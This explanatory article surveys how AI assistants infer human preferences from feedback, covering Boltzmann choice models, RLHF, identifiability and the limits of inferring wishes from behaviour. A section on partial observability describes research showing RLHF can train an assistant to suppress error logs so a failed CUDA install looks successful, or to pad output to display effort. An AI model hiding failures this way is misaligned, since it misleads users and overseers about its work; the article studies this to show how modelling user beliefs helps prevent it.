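# How AI Assistants Learn What People Want from Feedback, and the Assumptions That Requires

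## The problem: reading a person's wishes from their feedback

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what that person does. People can seldom write down, completely and in advance, what they want a machine to do, so the system estimates their wishes from feedback, such as a rating, a choice between two answers, a correction or a press of the off switch, and acts on the estimate. An assistant here means an AI system that acts for a person whose wishes it does not fully know. It may be a chatbot, a coding tool or a household robot.

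Suppose a writing assistant drafts an email and the user deletes the second paragraph. The paragraph may have contained a mistake, it may have been correct but too long for the recipient, or the user may have just settled the matter by phone. The deletion looks the same in all three cases, but next time the assistant should check its facts in the first case, write less in the second, and change nothing in the third.

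Even when an edit clearly concerns quality, a developer must decide how to train on it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study how to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on users' edits to drafts in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. A developer can treat the edited text as a demonstration and train the model to imitate it. The developer can also treat the edit as a preference, since the user evidently liked the new version better than the old one. A third option is to train the model to reduce the amount of text that users change. Misra and colleagues proved that these methods have different strengths, depending partly on the user. If someone repairs only half of a bad draft, the result is a poor text to imitate, but it is still better than the original.

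The problem also arises with simulated users. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to simulate a user with hidden preferences that varied with the type of document. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to edit a draft, it always made changes, even if the draft already satisfied the preference. They therefore had GPT-4 first decide whether the draft needed editing. Without that step, the presence of an edit would not have indicated whether the draft was good.

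### From a choice to a belief

Feedback is anything a person does that the assistant treats as evidence of their wishes. Explicit feedback is given in order to evaluate, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback comes from behaviour that had another purpose. The deletion is implicit because the user wanted to send an email, not to grade anything. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They explain that before an assistant can learn from a raw signal, some procedure has to translate it by linking it to a piece of behaviour and to a judgment of that behaviour. This step is trivial for a rating button, but it is most of the work of learning from a deletion.

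Two mathematical objects make the translation precise. A reward function, written r, scores outcomes or actions by how much the person wants them. A feedback model gives the probability of each piece of feedback for each reward function the person might have. (As Metz and colleagues note, a true reward function may not exist where people judge by taste and judge inconsistently. The mathematics goes ahead as if there were one.)

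With a feedback model in hand, the assistant can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Let P(r) be its belief in a candidate reward function before it observes the feedback c. Its belief afterwards is

P(r | c) = P(c | r) × P(r) / P(c)

where P(c | r) comes from the feedback model and P(c) is the probability of the feedback averaged over all the candidates. Belief shifts only if the feedback was likelier under some candidates than under others. If users delete mistaken, overlong and superfluous paragraphs equally often, a deletion gives the assistant no help in telling these cases apart.

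The usual feedback model treats the person as Boltzmann-rational. Such a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward), so better options are likelier but never certain:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ available to the person. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they come closer to always choosing the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that psychologists and economists use the same model widely. They derive it from a fairly modest premise, that the person settles for choices that fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. The Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy of all the patterns of choice that fit this premise, which roughly means that it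 adds the fewest further assumptions. That is a reason to adopt it when one knows little about the person, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way, and studies with participants find that they often don't.

With only two options, a and b, the formula becomes

P(a chosen over b) = exp(β × r(a)) / (exp(β × r(a)) + exp(β × r(b)))

and dividing top and bottom by exp(β × r(a)) gives

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(a) − r(b))))

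This is the Bradley–Terry model. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to every option's reward changes nothing. That difference is always multiplied by β, so a person with mild preferences and a high β can make the same choices as one with strong preferences and a low β. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

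A small example shows how much depends on β. A user wants either short drafts or detailed ones, and the assistant initially gives each possibility a 50% probability. The kind of draft the user wants is worth 2 more to them than the other kind. The assistant offers one draft of each kind three times, and the user picks the short one each time.

If β is 1, a user picks the kind they want with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%, and the other kind about 12% of the time. Each choice of the short draft is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely from a user who wants short drafts. Three such choices multiply the odds by exp(6), or about 403, and raise the assistant's belief in "short" to 99.8%, which is good grounds to stop offering detailed drafts. If β is 0.25, the user picks the kind they want only 62% of the time. Each choice then multiplies the odds by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, and three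 multiply them by 4.5, so the belief reaches only 82%. The assistant still sees a nearly one in five chance that the user wants detailed drafts, so it would do well to keep offering them or to ask. It would need twelve short choices in a row to reach the 99.8% that three choices give when β is 1.

Now suppose the true β is 0.25 but the assistant assumes it is 1. A user who wants detailed drafts will pick the short one three times in a row about 5% of the time, and the assistant will then be 99.8% sure of the wrong answer. More generally, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that the higher the β a learner assumes, the more its belief concentrates on a few reward functions. When the person has made a poor choice, the probability of that choice under their true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed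 β rises. Yet they found that earlier work often fixed β by rule of thumb or left it out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

One early remedy was to add a second kind of error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one option is far better. People then choose the better option at most 95% of the time, so a single choice can multiply the odds by at most 19, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry model sets no limit.

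### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Deleting a paragraph is not a choice between two drafts on a screen, and neither is pushing a robot's arm aside. Jeon and colleagues bring such signals under the same formula by treating each as a "reward-rational choice": the person picks, approximately rationally, from a set of options that may exist only in their head. The designer of the assistant has to supply two things. One is the set of options, C. The other is a grounding function, ψ, which assigns to each option the behaviour it stands for, because a reward function scores behaviour and has no score for a sentence or a button press. The probability of the feedback c is then

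P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))), summed over all c′ in C

If an option stands for several possible behaviours, their average reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)).

| Feedback | Options, C | What each option stands for, ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on display | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have performed | The behaviour itself |
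| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch, or doing nothing | Off: the behaviour so far, then standing still. Nothing: the rest of the robot's plan |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might have given | All behaviours consistent with the instruction, equally weighted |
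| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person had expected |
| State of the surroundings | Every state the surroundings could be in | The past human actions that would have led to that state |

The table treats pressing the off switch as a comparison between stopping now and carrying on, so the robot learns that the rest of its plan was worse than standing still and can use that lesson later. Punishment stands for the behaviour that the person expected because, in the experiments that Jeon and colleagues cite, people rewarded and punished relative to their expectations. The last row covers evidence that nobody meant to give, such as an untrodden carpet beside a well-worn path, which suggests that the residents have been avoiding the carpet.

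The meaning of an instruction depends partly on what else the person could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that could have told it to stand still. A robot that takes the unspoken alternatives into account concludes that the person wants it to get somewhere by a dry route.

The same reasoning applies to the deleted paragraph. Suppose the user either wants a corrected version of the paragraph or doesn't want it at all, with even odds beforehand and β = 1. For the first kind of user, a corrected paragraph is worth 2, no paragraph is worth 1, and the faulty paragraph is worth 0. For the second kind, no paragraph is worth 2 and either version is worth 0. If the assistant assumes that the user could only keep or delete the paragraph, the deletion raises its belief in "not wanted" from 50% to 55%. If it assumes that the user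 could also have corrected the text, the same deletion raises that belief to 76%, since a user who wanted the paragraph would probably have fixed it. These figures are invented, but Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes an implicit set of options, and that a designer who gets it wrong may infer the wrong reward.

An assistant that receives several kinds of feedback can multiply their probabilities together, using a separate β for each kind, as the drafts example did with three choices. This is valid only if the signals are independent once the reward function is fixed. If a user picked three short drafts in a hurry on the same train ride, the hurry may have affected all three choices, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

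Jeon and colleagues do not expect the scheme to cover every type of feedback. A designer can also write a feedback model for one signal, as Misra and colleagues did for edits. They assume that a user is more likely to turn draft y into draft y′ than the reverse, and that the ratio of the two probabilities equals the ratio of how often an ideal assistant would write y′ to how often it would write y. They also assume that the user has at least a small chance of arriving at the ideal text from any starting draft. From the first assumption they derive that pairs of original and edited drafts follow the Bradley–Terry model, so standard methods for learning from comparisons apply. Their feedback model does not fit a user who deletes a paragraph because of a phone call.

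### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The Bradley–Terry model is most widely used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned predictor of human judgments scores highly. Christiano and colleagues developed the modern form on Atari games and simulated robots, where people compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs and fitted a second network, the reward model, so that its scores made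 the contractors' choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry with β fixed at 1. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model from the first step.

Such data usually come from many people, mainly because so much is needed. The InstructGPT reward model drew on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, far more than one user would supply, and OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the labelling. Developers also want a model that suits the general public. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) reports that preference learning almost always pools many annotators, and that the reward model is not given the identity of the person who made each choice. In the InstructGPT data, pairs of contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Some of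 the disagreement must come from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, but a single Bradley–Terry model treats all of it as noise around one shared reward function.

Pooling people's feedback can harm those in the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule under which an answer ranks high if it wins a large share of its comparisons, regardless of how much the voters care. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms those who need the money. Pooling also means that someone other than the user may judge the answers. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors had not written most of the prompts they judged, and the researchers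 acknowledge that a labeller's reading of a prompt may differ from what its writer meant.

### What an assistant has to assume

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the standard model is too simple because feedback depends on the individual and the context and changes over time. Theirs is a position paper, with eighteen research questions and no experiments, so it identifies gaps in the model without measuring how much they matter. An assistant that learns from one person's feedback has to take a position, whether or not its designers notice, on at least the following:

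1. What options the person had in mind. A user who doesn't know that the assistant can shorten a paragraph has not turned down a shorter version by deleting the long one.
2. How noisy their choices are. The right β may differ between kinds of feedback as well as between people. Ghosal and colleagues point out that answering a comparison can be much easier than giving a demonstration.
3. Whether their errors are systematic. Boltzmann errors are commonest between options of nearly equal value and tend to wash out over many choices. A user who leans towards whichever draft comes first on the screen errs in the same direction every time, and more data then makes the assistant surer of a mistake.
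4. What they saw. Someone who approves a summary without having read the original can judge its style but not its accuracy. The gap can also run the other way, when the user knows of a phone call and the assistant does not.
5. Whether they were teaching. A user who knows that the assistant is learning may delete a tolerable paragraph to make a point, a possibility that the theory of assistance games takes up. Annotators whose choices go into a common pool have a motive of their own to exaggerate, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show, since doing so can pull the shared model towards their side.
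6. Whether their wishes are stable. The updating rule above gives a choice from last spring the same weight as one from this morning. A user who has since changed jobs, or who has learned from the assistant's own drafts what a good report looks like, may want something else by now.

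## Proofs: what feedback determines when the model of the person is right

Suppose the designer has chosen the right feedback model and the person will give unlimited feedback. The assistant can then offer every pair of options repeatedly until it knows exactly how often the person picks each one. After that, more comparisons would not resolve any remaining uncertainty about the reward function. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited feedback of the kind the assistant observes would recover it. Usually only part of it is identifiable, and which part depends on the kind of feedback.

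### Order, strength and scale

A person who never makes a mistake and prefers draft A to B and B to C will always pick the one they prefer from any pair. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 would produce these choices, and so would 10, 1 and 0. The assistant therefore learns only the order of the drafts, however often it asks. The order is enough to pick the best draft, but not to decide whether to take a risk. If the assistant can either deliver B for certain or take an equal chance of A or C, it should deliver B under the first set of rewards (9 against an average of 5) and gamble under the second (1 against 5).

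A person who makes Boltzmann errors reveals more. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in reward gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

where p is the share of choices that go to A. If 73% of choices favour A, the gap is ln(0.73/0.27)/β, or about 1/β. If 95% do, it is about 2.9/β. The error rate thus shows how strong the preference is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out the odd consequence that noisy comparisons can determine more about a reward function than perfect ones. They add that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

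The formula gives only differences between scores, so it does not determine the zero point. A designer can set it by convention, for example by scoring "do nothing" at zero, if the person has compared doing nothing with something else. A chain of comparisons must also connect every pair of options, a classical condition that *ResponseRank* (2025) restates for reward models. If a person has compared emails only with emails and reports only with reports, each group has its own zero point, and the assistant cannot tell whether the best email is worth more than the worst report.

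When β is unknown, the scale of the rewards can't be recovered either, because choices depend only on the gap multiplied by β. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a person picks the better of two options 90% of the time, and halving β lowers this to 75%, just as halving the gap would. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates rewards together with each crowdworker's reliability, and simply fixes the average reward at zero and the spread at one. This does no harm if the assistant only compares options with each other, since the ratios between gaps stay the same. It matters when the assistant has to weigh a reward against something measured separately, such as the burden of interrupting the user with a question.

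Absolute judgments can supply information that comparisons leave out. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers noise that may differ from one answer to the next. Comparisons then determine neither the zero point nor the scale of the reward. Knowing how likely each answer is to clear each of two fixed thresholds is enough to determine both, because it gives two equations for two unknowns, the answer's reward and its noise. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that with comparisons alone, and noise that can differ freely from pair to pair, any reward function that puts the answers in the right order fits the data.

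Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that training on comparisons loses the strength of preferences in practice as well. They proved that no method that learns only which of two answers is better can always select the language model that its developer would most prefer. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100, and model B improves the style on two others, which is worth 0.2 each time. B wins on two prompts out of three. Bradley–Terry is supposed to recover such strengths from error rates, but nearly everyone rejects a spelling mistake and nearly everyone rejects dangerous advice, so the two gaps look equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which leaves no error rate to measure. (A reward model can pool similar pairs, which helps with the second problem but not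 the first.)

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. Some of that advantage is expected, because only the first model was trained on amounts. The amounts were also hypothetical, since annotators didn't actually pay them. Still, the direction of the result is consistent with *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), which derives lower bounds on the information that comparisons lose and notes that even modest data on strength of preference can reduce the loss exponentially.

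### Which ambiguities matter

An assistant doesn't need to know the exact reward function if every candidate that fits the feedback leads it to act the same way. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. They put two reward functions in the same class if both would produce exactly the same feedback of a given kind, so even unlimited feedback can only identify the class. They also group reward functions by whether they give the same result for a given use, such as finding the best behaviour. The feedback is good enough for that use if any two reward functions in the same class also give the same result.

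They apply the test to Markov decision processes, in which an action taken in one state leads to a next state with some probability and each transition earns a reward. Besides the scale, two kinds of ambiguity recur. *Potential shaping* adds reward early and subtracts it later. It adds γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards. These additions cancel over a whole course of behaviour, apart from a term for the starting state, so the best behaviour stays the same in every environment. *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

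| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, β known | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete courses of behaviour, β known | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards of transitions that can never come up |
| Error-free choices between gambles over complete courses | The same, and the scale |
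| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches | Always the scale; in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour, β known | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Perfect behaviour, in all situations | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

If the assistant will work in the same environment where it learned, nearly all of these ambiguities don't prevent it from finding the best behaviour. Error-free comparisons are the exception because, as the three drafts illustrate, such comparisons don't show which gambles are worth taking.

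Redistribution can become dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose an assistant watches a user ask a colleague for meetings, and the colleague accepts half the time. From the user's behaviour, the assistant infers that asking is worth 2 on average. An acceptance might be worth 4 and a refusal 0, but the reverse fits equally well if the user asks out of politeness and hopes to be turned down. If a new colleague accepts 90% of the time, asking is worth 3.6 on the first reading and 0.4 on the second, and the assistant cannot tell from its observations which is right.

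Skalse and colleagues proved an extreme version of this. For any set of values for the available actions, some reward function fits everything observed in the old environment and gives the actions those values wherever the odds have changed. The theorem covers learning from behaviour, whether perfect or Boltzmann-rational, and assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. Boltzmann comparisons of outcomes do not have this gap, since the assistant could have asked the user to compare an accepted request with a refused one. Two kinds of feedback with different gaps also leave less ambiguity about the reward function together than either does alone. In a fixed environment, though, most kinds have similar gaps, and Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting feedback in several environments instead.

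### When the person is still finding out what they like

These results all assume that the person already knows what they want. But a new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before finding that they like thrillers most. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who repeatedly picks an action and then experiences its reward, while a predictor sees the actions but not the rewards. What the predictor can infer depends on how the learner learns, and the paper compares two definitions of learning.

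The weaker definition concerns regret, the shortfall in reward compared with the best available behaviour. In the simplest setting, where the learner faces the same choice every time, regret after T steps is

Regret(T) = T × R(a*) − Σ R(a_t), summed over t = 1 to T

where R is the true reward function, a* is the best action and a_t is the action at step t. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret, Regret(T)/T, shrinks to zero as T grows. The definition allows any method of learning that gets there.

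For such a learner, the predictor can do well by guessing at each step that the learner's previous action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total shortfall of these guesses is at most the learner's regret plus 1 for the first guess, because the guesses are the learner's actions delayed by one step. An assistant that acted on these guesses would soon do as well on average as the person. With several states, the predictor guesses the learner's last action in the current state, and the total shortfall is at most the regret plus 1 per state.

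The assistant cannot learn the values of the other actions. Suppose the subscriber watches only thrillers from the first evening. They have no regret whether they like only thrillers or like every genre equally. Any estimate must be far from at least one of these two reward functions, and later evenings provide no evidence to correct it, so the total error grows in proportion to T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this holds for every prediction method. An assistant in this position can infer that it should suggest thrillers, but not what to suggest when none are left.

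Their second definition says more about the learner's mistakes. A *Boltzmann learner* has a current estimate R̂_t of their own reward function and picks action a with probability proportional to exp(β × R̂_t(a)). The estimate has to converge on the truth: if one adds up its largest error at each step, the total may grow no faster than T^α for some α below 1. This learner keeps picking inferior options now and then, and the frequencies reveal the values. The predictor computes p_t(a), the share of past choices that went to action a, and inverts the Boltzmann formula:

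R_t(a) = (1/β) × (ln p_t(a) − the average of ln p_t over all actions) + a constant

The estimate includes a constant because the zero point is again undetermined. The predictor also has to know β. The estimate's error comes from chance differences between the observed frequencies and the learner's actual choice probabilities, and from the period when the learner's own estimate was wrong. If the learner's total error grows like √T, the predictor's grows only like √(T × log T), so the average error per step goes to zero. A similar bound holds with several states if states that the learner seldom visits are given less weight.

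The guarantee is weak for options that the learner dislikes. The bound applies only once the learner has tried every action, and it is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest one. With β = 1 and two options, the learner picks an option worth 5 less than its rival about once in 150 choices, which multiplies the bound by about 150. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method achieves a total error of order β × √(number of actions × T), without this penalty, and that a similar bound holds with several states. Error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the choice probabilities implied by the true and the estimated rewards. Both conjectures are open. The researchers also acknowledge that a Boltzmann learner is an unusual kind of learner, because the formula describes errors in choosing, not exploration. Under the formula, a subscriber who tries a documentary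 out of curiosity looks the same as one who half expects to enjoy it.

### When the person sees only part of what happened

People often judge work that they have not fully seen. A user who asks a chatbot to search the web reads the answer but not the pages that the chatbot consulted. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that the person forms a belief about what they did not see and makes Boltzmann choices according to the reward they expect under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as verdicts on what actually happened. Lang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns how good the behaviour looks to the person and trains the assistant to maximise that. (They assume that the same events always look the same.)

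They define two ways for this to go wrong, both relative to the truly best behaviour. *Deceptive inflation* means looking better while causing the person to overestimate the assistant more. *Overjustification* means causing the person to underestimate the assistant less, while lowering actual reward. Their main theorem says that if training selects behaviour that isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour is not among the best-looking, then at least one of the two must occur. The proof uses the fact that apparent reward minus true reward equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse, so this difference is larger for the selected behaviour. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimate must be lower, which is overjustification.

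In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs them. The user sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages during the CUDA installation, so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. A hidden failure subtracts a further r. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The table gives the average values when r = 1, first with a 50% chance of a successful installation and a user who puts the probability of a hidden failure at 50%, then with a 10% chance of success and a user who puts it at 90%.

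| After installing the drivers | True value, 50% case | Apparent value, 50% case | True value, 10%/90% case | Apparent value, 10%/90% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the assistant should try to install CUDA and log any errors. But hiding the errors looks better to the user whenever the user's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them even from a fairly distrustful user. In the second case, the installation is so likely to fail that the assistant should stop. But to a very suspicious user, stopping looks like a hidden failure, so RLHF trains the assistant to try anyway and log the errors.

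A second example shows how training can favour showing off effort. The assistant installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a package that prints nothing if it installs successfully. A sceptical user assumes that the silence means the assistant did not install it, so RLHF favours a version of the command that prints a long log, which the user would rather not read. A trusting user assumes that the silence means NumPy was installed, so RLHF favours skipping it.

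The person in these proofs is, if anything, too competent, since they make only Boltzmann errors and calculate expected rewards correctly. The harm comes from their not knowing how the assistant behaves. Lang and colleagues also show that for an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant chooses its actions, apparent and true reward would agree on average.

### What modelling beliefs repairs

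If the assistant knows what the user believes on seeing each log, it can interpret the feedback as a judgment of what the user thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated users on four versions of the two examples, and standard RLHF had failed in all four. Modelling the user's beliefs led to the truly best behaviour in three. They attribute one of these three successes to luck because, under their theory, the feedback in that case did not determine the answer.

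Feedback cannot rule out a change to the rewards that averages out to zero, under the user's beliefs, for every log they might see. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function that scores success with suppression very high and success without it correspondingly low fits every choice the user could make, and an assistant that adopted it would keep hiding errors. The NumPy example has no such gap, because the user's judgments of the other logs determine everything except the value of a silent success, and the judgment of silence then determines that value. When there is no gap, small mistakes about the user's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred rewards.

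Nobody could write down a user's beliefs about every possible sequence of events inside a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security hole. In this model, the person scores each item by adding up the values of the features they believe it has. If the assistant knows those beliefs, it can find the values by solving linear equations, which have exactly one solution when the items vary enough. In one example, a child's scores for four stories reveal how much she likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

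In another example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and overlooks the only security hole among them. Their scores carry no information about how bad a security hole is, so a reward function that rewards security holes fits them perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code with a hole the evaluator does notice solves the problem, provided the assistant knows which hole they noticed, even though the evaluator still misjudges the other piece.

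Lang and Forré relax even that requirement. The assistant can use a richer model of beliefs than the true one, as long as the richer model can represent everything the true one can and the feedback still leaves no gap. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this. The richer the model, the larger the gap may be, so the assistant may need more varied feedback to close it.

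Later work has extended the idea to other beliefs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) has the learner estimate people's beliefs about hidden states from its own model of how the environment works, and traces how errors in that model lead to errors in the estimated beliefs and then in the learned rewards. People also have beliefs about what the assistant will be able to do after training. Someone who expects it to make no mistakes may prefer a risky shortcut that a less capable assistant should avoid. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. An assistant that models only what people saw can therefore still misread their choices.

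## Proofs: what happens when the model of the person is unknown or wrong

The results so far assume that the designer knows how the person's wishes produce feedback. A designer who doesn't know this can try to learn it from the person's behaviour, along with the reward function, but this is impossible without some outside knowledge of people. The designer can instead assume a simple model, such as Boltzmann choice, which is safe for some errors in the model but not for others.

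### Telling wishes from competence

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The assistant sees only the behaviour, p(R). The paper considers the most favourable case for the assistant, in which it already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation could not help.

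Consider a chess player who always makes excellent moves. Presumably they want to win and play well. But a player who wanted to lose, and who always chose the worst possible move for that purpose, would make exactly the same moves. In general, let −p be the planner that treats any reward function the way p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R)

and a rational person who wants R behaves in every situation like a perfectly anti-rational person who wants −R. An assistant that settled on the wrong pair would work against its user at every step.

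Every reward function fits every behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. So the assistant cannot exclude any reward function. Whatever it does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half the largest possible regret.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the hypothesis that a chess player wants to lose and picks the worst moves for losing, even though it sounds convoluted. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the hypothesis is about as simple as the ordinary one that the player wants to win and picks good moves, because flipping the signs of both the goal and the way moves are chosen takes very little code.

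Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and acts this way anyway. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing. Each adds only a line or two of code to a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because the planner and reward function together must reproduce the behaviour. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would conclude that a user who keeps missing deadlines wants to miss them.

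In a sensible explanation, the planner must include many details of how people make choices. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined "sensible". Their proofs also assume a programming language in which operations such as flipping a sign are short. They show that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not solve the problem.

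The assistant needs a *normative assumption*, a belief about which reward functions are plausible or what counts as roughly rational that observation alone cannot establish. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she is likely to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that his hand is better. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would probably show which explanation is right, but only to an observer who already assumes a good deal about Alice.

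### How much knowledge of people is enough

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, reply that fairly modest assumptions rule out the absurd explanations. They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This alone is not enough, because the person could be anti-rational in all of those situations. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the assistant knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

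Suppose an assistant watches a user correct typing errors that the user clearly wants gone. An anti-rational user with that aim would have added errors. If the same user plans in the same way when rewriting a paragraph, the rewriting is an attempt to improve it. Shah and colleagues claim only that the impossibility result does not obviously rule out this approach. They don't prove that it recovers the right reward function, and in their simulations, errors from the neural network that learned the planner outweighed the benefit.

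Choosing between two sensible explanations is harder. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. An assistant that assumed the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. Observing the student on other tasks would help if the student makes the same kind of mistake everywhere, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people's biases probably vary with the kind of task.

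The impossibility result is therefore not a serious obstacle for a designer willing to assume that users mostly know what they are doing. But it shows that more behavioural data cannot replace such assumptions.

### A bias that choices cannot reveal

Two explanations can also be perfectly sensible and still fit a person's choices equally well. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study users who misperceive the results of their choices. Imagine a navigation assistant that sees which of two routes a commuter takes each morning, but not when they arrive. The north route gets them to work on time on 80% of days and the south route on 40%. The commuter registers 90% of punctual arrivals as punctual. They also register 30% of late arrivals as punctual, perhaps because ten minutes doesn't feel late. With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, the rate they perceive is

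perceived rate = u × true rate + v × (1 − true rate)

which gives 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78 for the north route and 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54 for the south route.

Biechy and colleagues proved that this commuter's choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an accurate commuter whose routes really are punctual 78% and 54% of the time. They assume that both commuters start with the same beliefs and choose by *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing a plausible punctuality rate for each route at random from their current beliefs and taking the route with the higher draw.

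The proof proceeds one day at a time. Both commuters start with the same beliefs, so on the first day they take each route with the same probability. Whichever route they take, they are equally likely to register a punctual arrival, so their beliefs and choices follow the same probabilities on the second day and every day after that. An assistant that gives each explanation a 50% probability at the start will still do so after a thousand mornings. In the paper's simulations, classifiers that received up to 800 choices identified the biased users 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

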